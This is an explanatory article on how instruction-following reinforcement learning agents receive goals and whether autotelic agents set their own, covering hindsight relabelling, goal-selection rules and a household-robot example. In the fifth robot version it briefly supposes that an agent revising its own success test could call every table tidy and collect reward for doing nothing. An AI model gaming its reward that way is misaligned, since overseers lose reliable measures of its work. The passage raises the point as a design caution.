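# Can Instruction-Following Reinforcement Learning Agents Set Their Own Goals?

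## How does a reinforcement learning agent learn to follow instructions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. An instruction-following agent receives its goals as sentences, such as "go to the red ball", and something outside the agent, sometimes a person but more often a few lines of code, judges whether it has succeeded. Researchers have trained such agents in grid puzzles, in video games and on robots. Whether such an agent could also set its own goals depends on what a goal is inside the system and where it comes from.

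At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, such as the contents of a room and the agent's position in it. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward function returns a number, the reward $R(s, a, s')$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards discounted. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in the traditional problem the agent has no access to the reward function itself. It receives only the rewards for the transitions it experiences.

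### One policy, many goals

A policy trained on one reward function learns one task. To train an agent that can fetch a key in one episode and open a door in the next, researchers use a separate reward function for each goal. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The encoding $z_g$ is a compact list of numbers that represents the goal and serves as input to the policy. The goal-achievement function $R_g$ measures whether, or how far, the agent has reached the goal, and supplies the reward. The set of goals that an agent can represent is its goal space.

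A goal needs both the test $R_g$, to determine which situations count as having reached it, and the encoding $z_g$, so that the policy can act differently depending on which test applies. For example, in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table. The encoding was the three coordinates of the box's target position, and the test returned 0 if the box lay within a fixed distance of that position and −1 otherwise.

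Sentences can express goals that coordinates cannot, such as "Find a red object or a wooden one," which covers an enormous number of situations that have little else in common. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu et al., 2019) gives the example of a driving agent whose state is the raw camera image. Countless different images are consistent with avoiding collisions, so a designer could never finish listing them as targets, but could state the goal as "avoid collisions."

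With goals in place, the policy becomes a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$: one network that picks its next action from the state and the goal together. The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected discounted reward, averaged over goals:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]\right]$$

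The term $p(g)$ is the distribution from which each episode draws its goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends. Someone has to choose this distribution. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the same kind of policy and the same discounted sum to train networks that have already learned from images and text, except that the policy sees only a partial observation of the state.

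### From a sentence to a goal

Neural networks work on numbers, so an instruction has to become a list of numbers before a policy can use it. The simplest way is to give each instruction its own position in the list. With fifty instructions, each one becomes a list of forty-nine zeros and a single 1. But then the list for "go to the green torch" has no more in common with the list for "go to the red torch" than with any other, and a new instruction has no position.

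A language encoder avoids this. It is a network that reads the words in order, updates an internal memory after each one, and outputs the final contents of that memory as $z_g$. Designers can train the encoder from scratch along with the policy, so that the same rewards shape both. Or they can take an encoder already trained on a large body of text, freeze it, and train the policy to use its output.

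Chan and colleagues compared these options in rooms built on the video game Doom, where an agent had to walk to objects on instruction. On simple instructions, agents succeeded 80% of the time whether they used one slot per instruction, an encoder trained alongside the agent or a frozen pretrained encoder. When pairs of instructions were joined with "and", the agent with separate slots fell to 24%, while the agent with the jointly trained encoder reached 97% and the one with the pretrained encoder 88%. On combinations held back from training, the two encoders scored 83% and 62% respectively. The pretrained encoder's advantage was in handling new words. An agent that used it and had trained on the simple instructions still succeeded about two times in three when one word was swapped for a synonym it had never seen. These averages come from only two training runs each, so the gap between 97%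 and 88% deserves little weight, but the drop to 24% is too large to put down to luck.

The encoder's training signal can also come from the function that checks whether a goal has been achieved. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built an agent named IMAGINE that trains this function jointly with an encoder, which turns each sentence into 100 numbers. The policy uses the same numbers as weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the features of every object in view by them, so the sentence determines which features affect its choice of action.

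An encoder captures how similar sentences are, but the agent still has to learn what they are about by connecting "red" with something it observes and "grasp" with something it does. Researchers call this problem grounding. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), the agent plays Craftax, a benchmark survival game, and receives each goal as text passed through a frozen encoder. The accompanying description warns against assuming that the policy can reason in language or knows anything about the game beforehand.

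Text can also be used in reinforcement learning without stating a goal. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, separate language-conditional tasks, where language is part of the problem, from language-assisted ones, where it only makes learning easier. The text serves as the goal $g$ only in language-conditional tasks. In their example game, which has ladders, keys and rolling skulls, "Go down the ladder and walk right immediately" is an instruction the agent has to carry out. A line from the manual explaining that a key opens doors of its own colour helps the agent pursue whatever goal it already has. Removing the text would make a language-assisted task harder but would eliminate a language-conditional one. Luketina and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear, because a long series of step-by-step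 instructions is often a hint about how to solve a problem that exists without it. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses the same division.

### Learning from failure

An agent that earns reward only on complete success may never earn any. Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem in which the state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, because with more bits an untrained agent almost never reaches the goal, so nearly all its episodes score equally badly. With hindsight relabelling, the same algorithm solved the task with up to 50 bits.

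An agent can learn from a failed episode if the training program treats what the episode achieved as if it had been the goal. Suppose an agent in a room with a red cat, a blue dog and a sofa is given the instruction "grasp the red cat", but after ten steps it ends up holding the blue dog. All ten steps earn 0 under the goal-achievement function for "grasp the red cat". The training program stores this episode, then stores a second copy with the encoding of "grasp the blue dog" in place of the original. It recomputes the copy's rewards using the goal-achievement function for the new goal, which gives 0 for the first nine steps and 1 for the tenth. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the first step rises from 0 to $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. When the learning algorithm later draws this copy from memory, it raises its estimate of those ten actions as a way to grasp a blue dog. Because the encoder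 builds both sentences from shared words, some of what the network learns about grasping should carry over to the cat.

This is legitimate because the goal affects only what the agent does, not how the room responds. The same ten actions would have put the dog in the agent's grip under any instruction. The method needs an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. It also needs the first copy of the episode, because an agent that saw only successes would have no examples of failing at an instruction. Chan and colleagues found such negative examples necessary in their experiments.

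When goals are coordinates, finding the substitute goal is trivial because the box's final position can serve as the goal. Instructions are harder because the outcome, such as a gripper holding a blue dog, has to be described in words. Chan and colleagues used a program that generated descriptions from the game's internal state, for instance that an agent sent to the armour had reached the blue torch. Stopping these descriptions after the first 1% of training did little harm to the result.

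*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) removed the outside describer. Its agent had to pick one object out of ten in a grid world, following instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". Each success paired a final state with the instruction it satisfied, and a second network learned from these pairs to write an instruction for any final state. After 1,000 successes this network was right only about 18% of the time, but relabelling with its guesses was already enough for the policy to start learning. The network's accuracy eventually reached 78%, and the agent did nearly as well as one with a perfect describer, which quickly reached about 40% success. Without relabelling, the agent was still at about 10% after five million steps. In a separate test, the agent kept 80% of its performance even with a describer that got each attribute of the object wrong half the time.

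The agent writes goal sentences that nobody gave it, but only about episodes that are already over. Relabelling changes the records the policy learns from, while the next instruction still comes from the environment, so the agent is not setting its own goals. The 1,000 successes that taught the second network to write also came from the environment.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) still uses the method. It describes goals as sets of logical statements and relabels failures with parts of the original goal, which produces easier goals that grow more complex as the agent improves.

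### From one network per task to pretrained models

The idea of training one agent to pursue many goals is older than deep learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is learning, and showed that knowledge gained while pursuing one goal transferred to others. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) used a single learned function, $V(s, g)$, to estimate the reward to expect from state $s$ when the goal is $g$. The function gave useful estimates even for goals it had not been trained on. Hindsight relabelling, introduced in 2017, greatly reduced the training such agents needed.

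In the same year, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to follow language instructions in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*. They put the agent in a room with two objects and gave it one of 59 words, which described only one of the objects. The agent received a reward of 1 for selecting the right object and −1 for selecting the wrong one. It learned nothing from reward alone in millions of episodes. It began to learn once the researchers added side tasks, such as predicting the next image or guessing the instruction from what was in view.

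*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) then gave the field a common benchmark, a grid world with 19 levels of difficulty and a small artificial subset of English that allows $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ different instructions. One program generates each instruction along with a room or maze, and another, the verifier, checks whether the agent has carried the instruction out. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for a quicker finish, so even this simple test reflects its designers' preference about how the agent should behave. Learning was slow. An agent needed roughly a million episodes of reinforcement learning to reach 99% success at walking to a named object in a single room. On the hardest level, which the researchers attempted only by imitation, the agent reached 77% after a million demonstrations. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020)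 raised that to 90.4% with three small changes to the network.

Few people in 2026 would build a practical instruction follower from a small policy with a separate encoder. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how agents trained from scratch gave way to agents with pretrained word and sentence encoders, and then to vision-language-action models. These models start from a network trained on internet-scale text and images and learn to output actions when the instruction appears in their prompt. Much of that learning is imitation of recorded behaviour. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists one model from 2024, $\pi_0$, as trained on around 10,000 hours of its developers' own robot data. The older design persists in research on how agents learn, where pretrained knowledge of words and objects would confound the experiment.

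### Who supplies the goal

The formula $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the same whoever supplies the goal $g$. Colas and colleagues describe IMAGINE as "language-conditioned" but not "language-instructed", because its policy takes sentences as goals but nobody gives it instructions. Agents that generate their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them are called autotelic, and they can use the same methods described above.

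*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that most goal-conditioned methods still work with goals specified in advance. In the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, the simulator drew the instruction at random and scored the outcome. In BabyAI, the mission generator produced the instruction and the verifier scored the outcome. The 2026 Craftax agent gets a reward of 1 when it achieves the selected goal and nothing for anything else it accomplishes, however useful.

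Writing the test of success is often the hardest part of the job. In a grid world, code can look up whether the agent holds a blue dog. No such list of facts exists for a robot, so developers increasingly train a separate model to judge its progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) finds that most of these models take the goal as language, which can leave the physical details of progress open, especially in long tasks. Someone still has to decide what counts as progress. The SIMA Team writes that, until recently, reinforcement learning "largely sidestepped" the questions of which outcome to pursue and how to determine progress towards it. This was possible because researchers had answered both questions before training began. In standard training, the agent learns how to reach goals, while people supply the list of goals, choose which one to pursue in each episode,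 and define the test of success.

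## What counts as an agent setting its own goals?

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, surveyed agents that learn from people and agents that learn by exploring alone. They concluded that instruction followers are not truly autotelic, because such agents "do not set their own goals." They use autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), for an agent that can set its own goals and learn to achieve them using its own learning signals. However skilfully they carry out instructions, instruction followers fail the first condition because a person or a program supplies each instruction, and most also fail the second because something outside them scores the result.

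An agent can be autotelic even if other people influence it. Sigaud and colleagues judge that an agent that decided everything without regard for anyone's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They settle on a weaker notion, in which other people may affect what the agent tends to choose as long as the agent makes the choice itself. Their model is a child at play, whom adults can influence but not fully control.

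### Curious agents without goals

The survey of autotelic agents by Colas and colleagues sorts learning agents by whether they represent goals and, if so, where the goals come from. Externally motivated goal-conditioned agents receive their goals from outside. Intrinsically motivated goal-conditioned agents have the same kind of policy but generate their own goals, and the survey calls them autotelic.

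Other agents have intrinsic motivation but no goals. Intrinsic motivation is a reward that the agent computes from its own learning or experience, such as a bonus for novelty. Suppose an agent in a maze earns a bonus whenever the next image differs from the one it predicted. Over many episodes it will learn to head for unfamiliar rooms, but its policy has no input that could specify a destination, so nothing can direct it to the north wing rather than the south wing. Colas and colleagues take their notion of a goal from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who define it as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. A novelty bonus alone is not enough to make the maze agent autotelic, because the agent doesn't represent any particular thing to approach.

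### What form the goal takes and who supplies it

An agent's goals can be sentences without anyone giving it orders. Colas and colleagues call IMAGINE "language-conditioned" because its goals are expressed in language, but not "language-instructed", because a simulated companion describes what the agent has done but doesn't tell it what to do.

Either can occur without the other. The robot arm in the hindsight experiments received its targets as coordinates, so it followed instructions without any language. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) proposed an agent that follows sentences although its policy doesn't take language as input. A goal generator turns each sentence into non-linguistic goals that an existing policy can already pursue.

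Sigaud and colleagues describe a block-moving agent of this type called DECSTR. When it receives "put the red block close to the blue block", its generator samples one of the many arrangements that fit, and the agent can retry with a different one. Whether DECSTR sets its own goals has no simple yes-or-no answer, because the speaker decides that the two blocks should end up close together but the agent decides which arrangement to build.

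### Five parts of setting a goal

Five parts of goal-setting can each lie inside or outside the agent. A part is inside if the agent supplies it while running, without waiting for a person or the program that simulates its world to provide it. Designers write the first version of every part either way, and whether that makes the resulting goals theirs is a separate, philosophical question.

Every goal-conditioned system has a goal space and a goal-achievement function. It also needs a goal generator, which produces candidate goals, and goal selection, which chooses the one to pursue now. A program that picks a random point in a maze does both at once, so many papers treat generation and selection as one step. Selection becomes a separate step when an agent can generate more goals than it has time to try. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) lists generation and selection as separate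 abilities that an autotelic agent can learn, along with representing and achieving goals.

The fifth part is the standard by which the agent prefers one goal to another. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, called this standard "motivation" and gave greed as an example. Greed is not a goal, because it does not describe a state of the world to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. In a reinforcement learning agent, the counterpart of motivation is the rule that ranks candidate goals, such as a preference for goals the agent has rarely tried.

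Existing systems have some of these parts inside the agent and some outside. AGILE, an agent that Colas and colleagues discuss in their survey, learned its own test of success from expert examples but did not generate its own goals. The opposite arrangement is more common. In 21 of the 27 systems that the survey's table lists as autotelic, the agent chooses what to attempt but engineers define what success is. Twelve of those 21 also use goal encodings that engineers defined in advance, while the other nine learn their encodings. The remaining six systems learn both the encodings and the reward functions.

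### One household robot, five versions

Imagine a household robot with one arm and a policy trained on forty sentences, such as "wipe the table" and "put the cup in the sink". Each version below changes one thing about the one before it.

| | 1. Spoken commands | 2. Random draw | 3. Learning progress | 4. New sentences | 5. Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | outside | outside | outside | partly inside | partly inside |
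| Goal generator | outside | outside | outside | inside | inside |
| Goal selection | outside | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Goal-achievement function | outside | outside | outside | learned from people's examples | inside |
| Standard of preference | the user's wishes | none | developers' formula, robot's own record | developers' formula, robot's own record | developers' formula, robot's own record |

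In the first version a user speaks each command, and a camera program that the developers wrote checks the result. The robot decides how to move its arm, but it stands idle when nobody speaks.

The second version draws a sentence at random from the list of forty whenever the house is empty. This change took only a line or two of code, but selection now happens inside the robot. The robot has no basis for preferring one sentence over another, since each is equally likely to be drawn. It still meets the survey's minimum, because Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals autotelic.

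The third version picks goals by learning progress, the recent change in its success rate. Suppose it wiped the table successfully in 4 of its first 20 attempts and 11 of the next 20, raising its success rate by 35 percentage points, from 20% to 55%. It still closes the drawer 95% of the time and has never threaded a needle, so its progress on both is zero. It will mostly practice wiping the table until it stops improving. The developers chose this formula, but the success rates come from the robot's own attempts. Two identical robots in different kitchens would come to pick different goals, and the developers could not predict which ones.

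The fourth version combines parts of listed sentences into new ones. For example, it can turn "put the cup in the sink" and "put the towel in the drawer" into "put the cup in the drawer", which is not on the list. A checker with forty entries cannot score this, and the new generator is of little use without a test that also works for new sentences. The developers replace the checker with a network trained on examples that people have labelled as successes or failures. The generator will also produce "put the sink in the cup", which the selection rule has to learn not to select. The goal space is larger but still limited by the robot's words and sensors, so a robot without a microphone cannot aim for a quieter kitchen.

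The fifth version of the robot changes its own test of success. At first, "tidy the table" counts as done only when the table is empty. The robot then notices that its users always leave a fruit bowl out, and begins to accept a table with a bowl on it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates two questions: whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for success come from the system or from outside. The robot now evaluates itself, but it still uses its users' criterion, which it has learned to apply more accurately. The criterion would be the robot's own if it decided, against its users' habits, that plates stacked on the table count as tidy. But such a robot could also decide that every table is tidy and collect full reward for doing nothing, so its designers would have to keep some check on the revisions.

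Even the fifth robot ranks its goals by the formula it had in the third version. If it began to give less weight to improving and more to, say, saving electricity, that formula would have changed too.

Researchers disagree about where on this scale autotelic agents begin. The second version meets the survey's minimum. Sigaud and colleagues also require the agent's own learning signals, which the second and third versions lack as long as the developers' camera program scores them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes autotelic agents as generating goals based on learning progress and finding it rewarding to approach them. The third version is closest to this description. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) counts simpler agents as autotelic but says that too few can form new abstractions or imagine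 creative goals, which the robot first attempts in the fourth version. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* sets the strictest standard. It finds that in reinforcement learning the criteria remain external because the reward function defines them.

### Choosing the means and choosing the end

An agent following an instruction may still set many subgoals, which are goals it adopts as steps towards another goal. For example, a robot told to make tea can decide to fill the kettle and then fetch a cup. Engineers build this ability with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy sets goals for a low-level policy and learns from a reward for the larger task.

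The low-level policy's goals come from inside the robot, which generates them, selects among them and may check for itself whether it has reached them. But the robot prefers filling the kettle to opening the window only because filling the kettle helps to make tea, which the user wanted. If the user asks for a clean table instead, the robot has no further reason to fill the kettle. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, the cognitive scientist Castelfranchi (2011) states the general principle that means derive their value from their ends.

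The survey by Colas and colleagues is not entirely consistent on this point. Some methods discover useful subgoals and build reusable behaviours, called options, for reaching them. The survey excludes these methods from the autotelic family because their high-level goals come from outside. Yet its table of autotelic systems includes HAC and HIRO, two hierarchical methods that choose subgoals to earn a higher-level reward. By the same reasoning, HAC and HIRO should count only when the agent also chooses the top-level goal.

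In research on systems of many interacting programs, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*. A robot that decides how to make tea has executive autonomy. Motivational autonomy requires an agent to have its own goals, and Castelfranchi later described it as the complete form of autonomy.

Luck and d'Inverno made a similar distinction with a hierarchy of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even someone else's, so a cup is an agent while someone uses it to hold coffee. An autonomous agent generates goals from its own motivations. Such agents are necessary in their theory because goals passed from one agent to another must originate somewhere.

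Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot that fits tyres to cars through a series of subgoals. When its power runs low, it may drop the tyres and generate a new goal of recharging. This is a hard case for the distinction between goals and subgoals. If the robot recharges only so that it can fit more tyres, then recharging is a subgoal. Luck and d'Inverno trace it to a separate motivation, which they call hunger, and that makes it a goal in its own right. To tell which it is, an observer would need to know whether the robot would still recharge if no more cars were coming, since it would go to the charger in either case when it had more tyres to fit.

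Luck and d'Inverno also held that autonomy is absolute, meaning that an agent either has it or does not. For Castelfranchi, autonomy is relational, so an agent is autonomous from someone, with respect to some goal, in some context. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later conceded that independence in achieving goals comes in degrees, but they still treated the ability to generate goals as all or nothing, openly ignoring "possibilities of degrees of goal generation". Those degrees matter for the household robot, because its last four versions all choose goals in some sense yet differ a great deal. Castelfranchi's view fits them better. The third version, for example, is autonomous from its user about what to practise but not from its developers about what counts as done.

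In Castelfranchi's account, an agent can also obey an order and keep its motivational autonomy, provided it adopts the other's goal for some motive of its own and could refuse. He contrasts this with goals that someone imposes or writes in from outside, where the agent has no real choice. An ordinary instruction follower gets its goals in the second way, because the instruction goes straight into the policy's input and the agent has no step at which it could decline. The same holds for some autotelic agents when a person steps in. Sigaud and colleagues describe GANGSTR, a block-stacking agent that normally chooses its own goals but immediately pursues any goal its tutor proposes. They would like future agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own.

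### The same policy in two different systems

Colas and colleagues say in their survey that engineers can often convert an externally motivated agent into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside it. The second household robot differs from the first in this way. Suppose the developers copy the trained network from one robot to the other. Given "wipe the table" and the same view of the kitchen, both robots assign the same probability to every arm movement, because the policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ has no input for who chose $g$. Whether an agent sets its own goals is therefore a property of the whole system, including whatever feeds goals to the policy.

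The two networks are identical at first, but further training will gradually make them different because the robots' distributions of goals $p(g)$ differ. The second robot practises all forty goals equally often, while the first practises whatever its user asks for, which may be the same three chores every day.

The same GANGSTR agent design can set its own goals or follow instructions. In one experiment, its developers varied the share of episodes in which a tutor set the goals. Sigaud and colleagues describe 0% as pure autotelic learning, where the agent sets all its own goals, and 100% as pure instruction following.

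Sometimes an agent can be counted as autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, without any change to its code. At the start of each episode, Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a number that sets the relative weight of the game's score and the program's own novelty bonus. Its developers did not describe this number as a goal, and they treated the mechanism that picks it as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that one can regard the number as a goal encoding and the mechanism as part of the agent, which makes Agent57 autotelic.

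*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on several prior choices, including where to draw its boundary. The paper mentions a learning program whose boundary could include its random number generator and every layer of its network, or only the last few layers. Similarly, the second household robot picks its own goals if we draw its boundary around the random number generator, but receives them from outside if we exclude the generator, even though it is mounted on the robot's back. One could object that a property that depends on where we draw a boundary is not much of a property, but if the paper is right, this objection applies to agency in general.

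Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, arguing philosophically and without a formal proof. For practical purposes, "arbitrary" seems too strong. The second robot keeps working when the house is empty and the first does not, wherever the boundary is drawn. Whether a user can see or replace the next goal doesn't depend on the boundary either. A reasonable convention is to draw the boundary around everything that runs without further input from people, and to state it whenever one calls an agent autotelic.

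*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes classifying an agent by whether someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation to act on that person's behalf which the person can revoke. An agent is delegated if someone holds such a mandate and autonomous if nobody does, even if all its goals originally came from outside. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Under this criterion, the third household robot would be a delegated agent as long as it practises under a mandate that its user can withdraw, although it picks every goal itself. An agent can therefore be both autotelic and delegated, because the mandate determines who has to answer for what it does, not where its next goal comes from.

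## How does an agent decide which goal to practise next?

An autotelic agent uses a selection rule to choose its next goal at the start of each episode. The rule matters because an agent that knows thousands of sentences describing goals doesn't have time to practise each goal enough to learn it, and many will be impossible or too easy to teach it anything.

### One pass through the training loop

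The survey of autotelic agents by Colas and colleagues sets out a general training loop. Here is one pass through it for the household robot, in the version that picks its goals by learning progress:

1. The robot observes its starting state, a kitchen with plates spread over the counter.
2. The selection rule draws a goal, "stack the plates", and the encoder turns the sentence into numbers.
3. The policy acts on that goal until the episode ends. The robot pushes two plates together and knocks a cup into the sink.
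4. The robot stores each step in memory as a state, an action and the next state.
5. For training, it draws a batch of steps from memory, old ones included, and relabels some of them with hindsight. The steps that moved the cup may now count as an attempt at "put the cup in the sink".
6. The goal-achievement function computes a reward for each step under its current label.
7. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses those rewards to update the policy.
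8. The robot updates its selection rule with the result, which here is one more failure at stacking plates.

This loop differs from the training of an ordinary instruction follower only in steps 2 and 8. More advanced autotelic agents also update their goal encodings and their goal-achievement function at the end of each pass.

In this loop, the policy earns reward only for reaching goals, while learning progress affects which goals the agent selects. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) used learning progress in step 5 as well as step 2. If its agent had a 60% chance of selecting one kind of goal, that kind also supplied 60% of each training batch.

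### Four selection rules

Suppose the robot's list of goals includes "flip the coin to heads". The robot will always succeed half the time, because the result is random. This goal helps show how the common selection rules differ.

Uniform sampling gives every goal the same chance of being chosen. It doesn't need an estimate of the agent's ability, so it avoids estimation errors, but it wastes practice on goals the agent cannot learn. In one CURIOUS experiment, an agent faced four kinds of goal that it could learn and seven that it could not. It would devote 64% of its attempts to the impossible ones if it chose uniformly.

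Novelty rules favour goals in parts of the goal space that the agent has rarely reached. Some systems in the survey train a model of how densely past outcomes cover the space, then sample goals from the sparse regions. This spreads practice widely, but the agent may rarely reach a goal because it has no control over the outcome. For example, it would rarely achieve "Make the neighbour's dog bark" however long it practised.

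Rules based on intermediate difficulty favour goals that the agent reaches some of the time, on the assumption that it is ready to learn them. GoalGAN, another system in the survey, trains a network to generate goals whose success rate falls in a middle range. Such a rule would keep the robot flipping coins forever, because a 50% success rate due to chance looks the same as one due to a half-learned skill.

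An agent that chooses goals by learning progress favours those on which its success rate is changing. Its true success rate on the coin goal never changes, so with perfect measurements it would practise that goal only as often as any other on which it makes no progress.

Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty can still work well where chance plays little part. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested this in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary-school science. The agents practised 14 goals in a kitchen, leading up to freezing and boiling water, with about 800 actions available at each step. Over ten runs each, an agent that favoured goals it reached about half the time scored 87.3 (standard deviation 5.0), against 77.8 (8.8) for an otherwise identical agent that chose goals uniformly. The gap was larger on the hardest goals, 76.4 against 55.5,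 but those scores varied so much that its size is uncertain.

The same experiments showed that the choice of memories to replay can matter even more than the choice of goals to attempt. Easy goals fill the memory quickly. An agent acting at random for 800,000 steps came across an open, empty freezer 4,975 times but a running sink with water in it only 68 times. When the training program replayed memories in proportion to how many each goal had, the agent scored 50.3. When the program first picked a goal at random and then a memory relevant to it, so that rare goals came up as often as common ones, the score rose to 71.9 overall and from 17.2 to 50.5 on the hardest goals. Also weighting the replay by each goal's difficulty made almost no difference.

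Good relabelling also makes poor goal selection less harmful. Teodorescu and colleagues gave one agent a fixed list that mixed the 14 real goals with 100 nonsense ones about substances with made-up names. It scored 67.7, not significantly below the basic agent's 71.9. Attempts at the nonsense goals still led to varied behaviour, and the agent could learn from some of it because a program described what the agent had achieved.

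### Calculating learning progress

CURIOUS sorts goals into $N$ kinds and records each test of the agent's ability as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The agent's competence on kind $i$, written $C_i$, is its average over the last $l$ results. Its learning progress after $n$ results is the difference between that average and the one before it:

$$LP_i = C_i(n) - C_i(n - l)$$

The probability of choosing kind $i$ combines a uniform share with a share proportional to progress:

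$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_{j} |LP_j|}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of choices made uniformly at random. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the robot has three goals, each treated as its own kind. Their progress adds up to 0.26.

| Goal | Success rate | Progress | Uniform share | Share from progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
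| Switch on the lamp | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.01 | 6.7% | 3.1% | 10% |
| Stack the plates | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 6.7% | 76.9% | 84% |
| Thread the needle | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.7% | 0% | 7% |

Without the uniform share, the robot would never try the needle again or find out that it had become learnable. The formula also uses the absolute value of progress, so the robot also practises skills that are getting worse. If its success with the lamp fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the lamp and the plates would each get about 47% of its attempts.

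Colas and colleagues tested the CURIOUS agent on a simulated robot arm with four kinds of task: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking two cubes. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.4. In the five runs they plotted, the agent always learned reaching first and pushing second, but the order of the last two varied. A few lucky early successes at stacking raised the agent's measured progress on that task, so it practised stacking more and succeeded more often.

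The researchers also shifted where the arm perceived one cube to be partway through training, by as much as the tolerance for success. Agents that chose what to practise based on their progress recovered 95% of their earlier performance within 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000. The advantage of choosing by progress grew as they added impossible tasks.

### How noise can look like progress

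An agent has to estimate its success rate from its record of successes and failures, and when the record is short, the estimate can rise or fall by luck. If the robot compares its last 20 coin flips with the 20 before, the two success rates will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average, even though its ability has not changed. These rises and falls do not cancel out, because the formula takes the absolute value of each difference.

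If the coin, with its apparent progress of 0.125, were added to the three goals above, it would get about 31% of the robot's attempts, and stacking plates would fall from 84% to 57%. The needle doesn't cause this problem, because a goal that always fails has a record of all zeros.

Longer records reduce the noise. With 300 results in each average, as in CURIOUS, the coin's apparent progress falls to about 3 points. But the agent then needs 600 results for each kind of goal before it can compare two full averages. CURIOUS sets aside one episode in ten for tests, spread evenly over the kinds of goal. During these tests, the agent acts without the randomness it uses to explore. With four kinds, 600 tests of one kind would take about 24,000 episodes. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that this delay can keep the agent practising tasks it has already mastered and make it slow to notice ones that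 have become learnable.

The survey mentions another remedy, multiplying progress by the failure rate. This greatly reduces false progress on goals that the agent almost always reaches, but it only halves the false progress on the coin.

### Estimating progress over thousands of sentences

Keeping a separate record for each goal stops working when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, an average of 20 attempts per goal. One comparison method kept a record of 100 outcomes for each goal and compared the newer half with the older half, but 20 attempts would fill only a fifth of that record.

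Testing every goal at regular intervals would take too many episodes. Testing each goal just once after every 1,000 training episodes would mean 25 test episodes for each training episode. Separate records for each goal also go out of date, because practising one goal can improve performance on others. An agent that learns to grow carrots may also be able to grow tomatoes, but its record for tomatoes won't change until it tries growing them.

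CURIOUS avoids these problems by sorting goals into a few groups in advance. This sorting requires an expert who knows which goals belong together, and it hides differences within each group. Brief tests suggested that CURIOUS could handle at least ten learnable groups, and its developers expected it to fail with many more.

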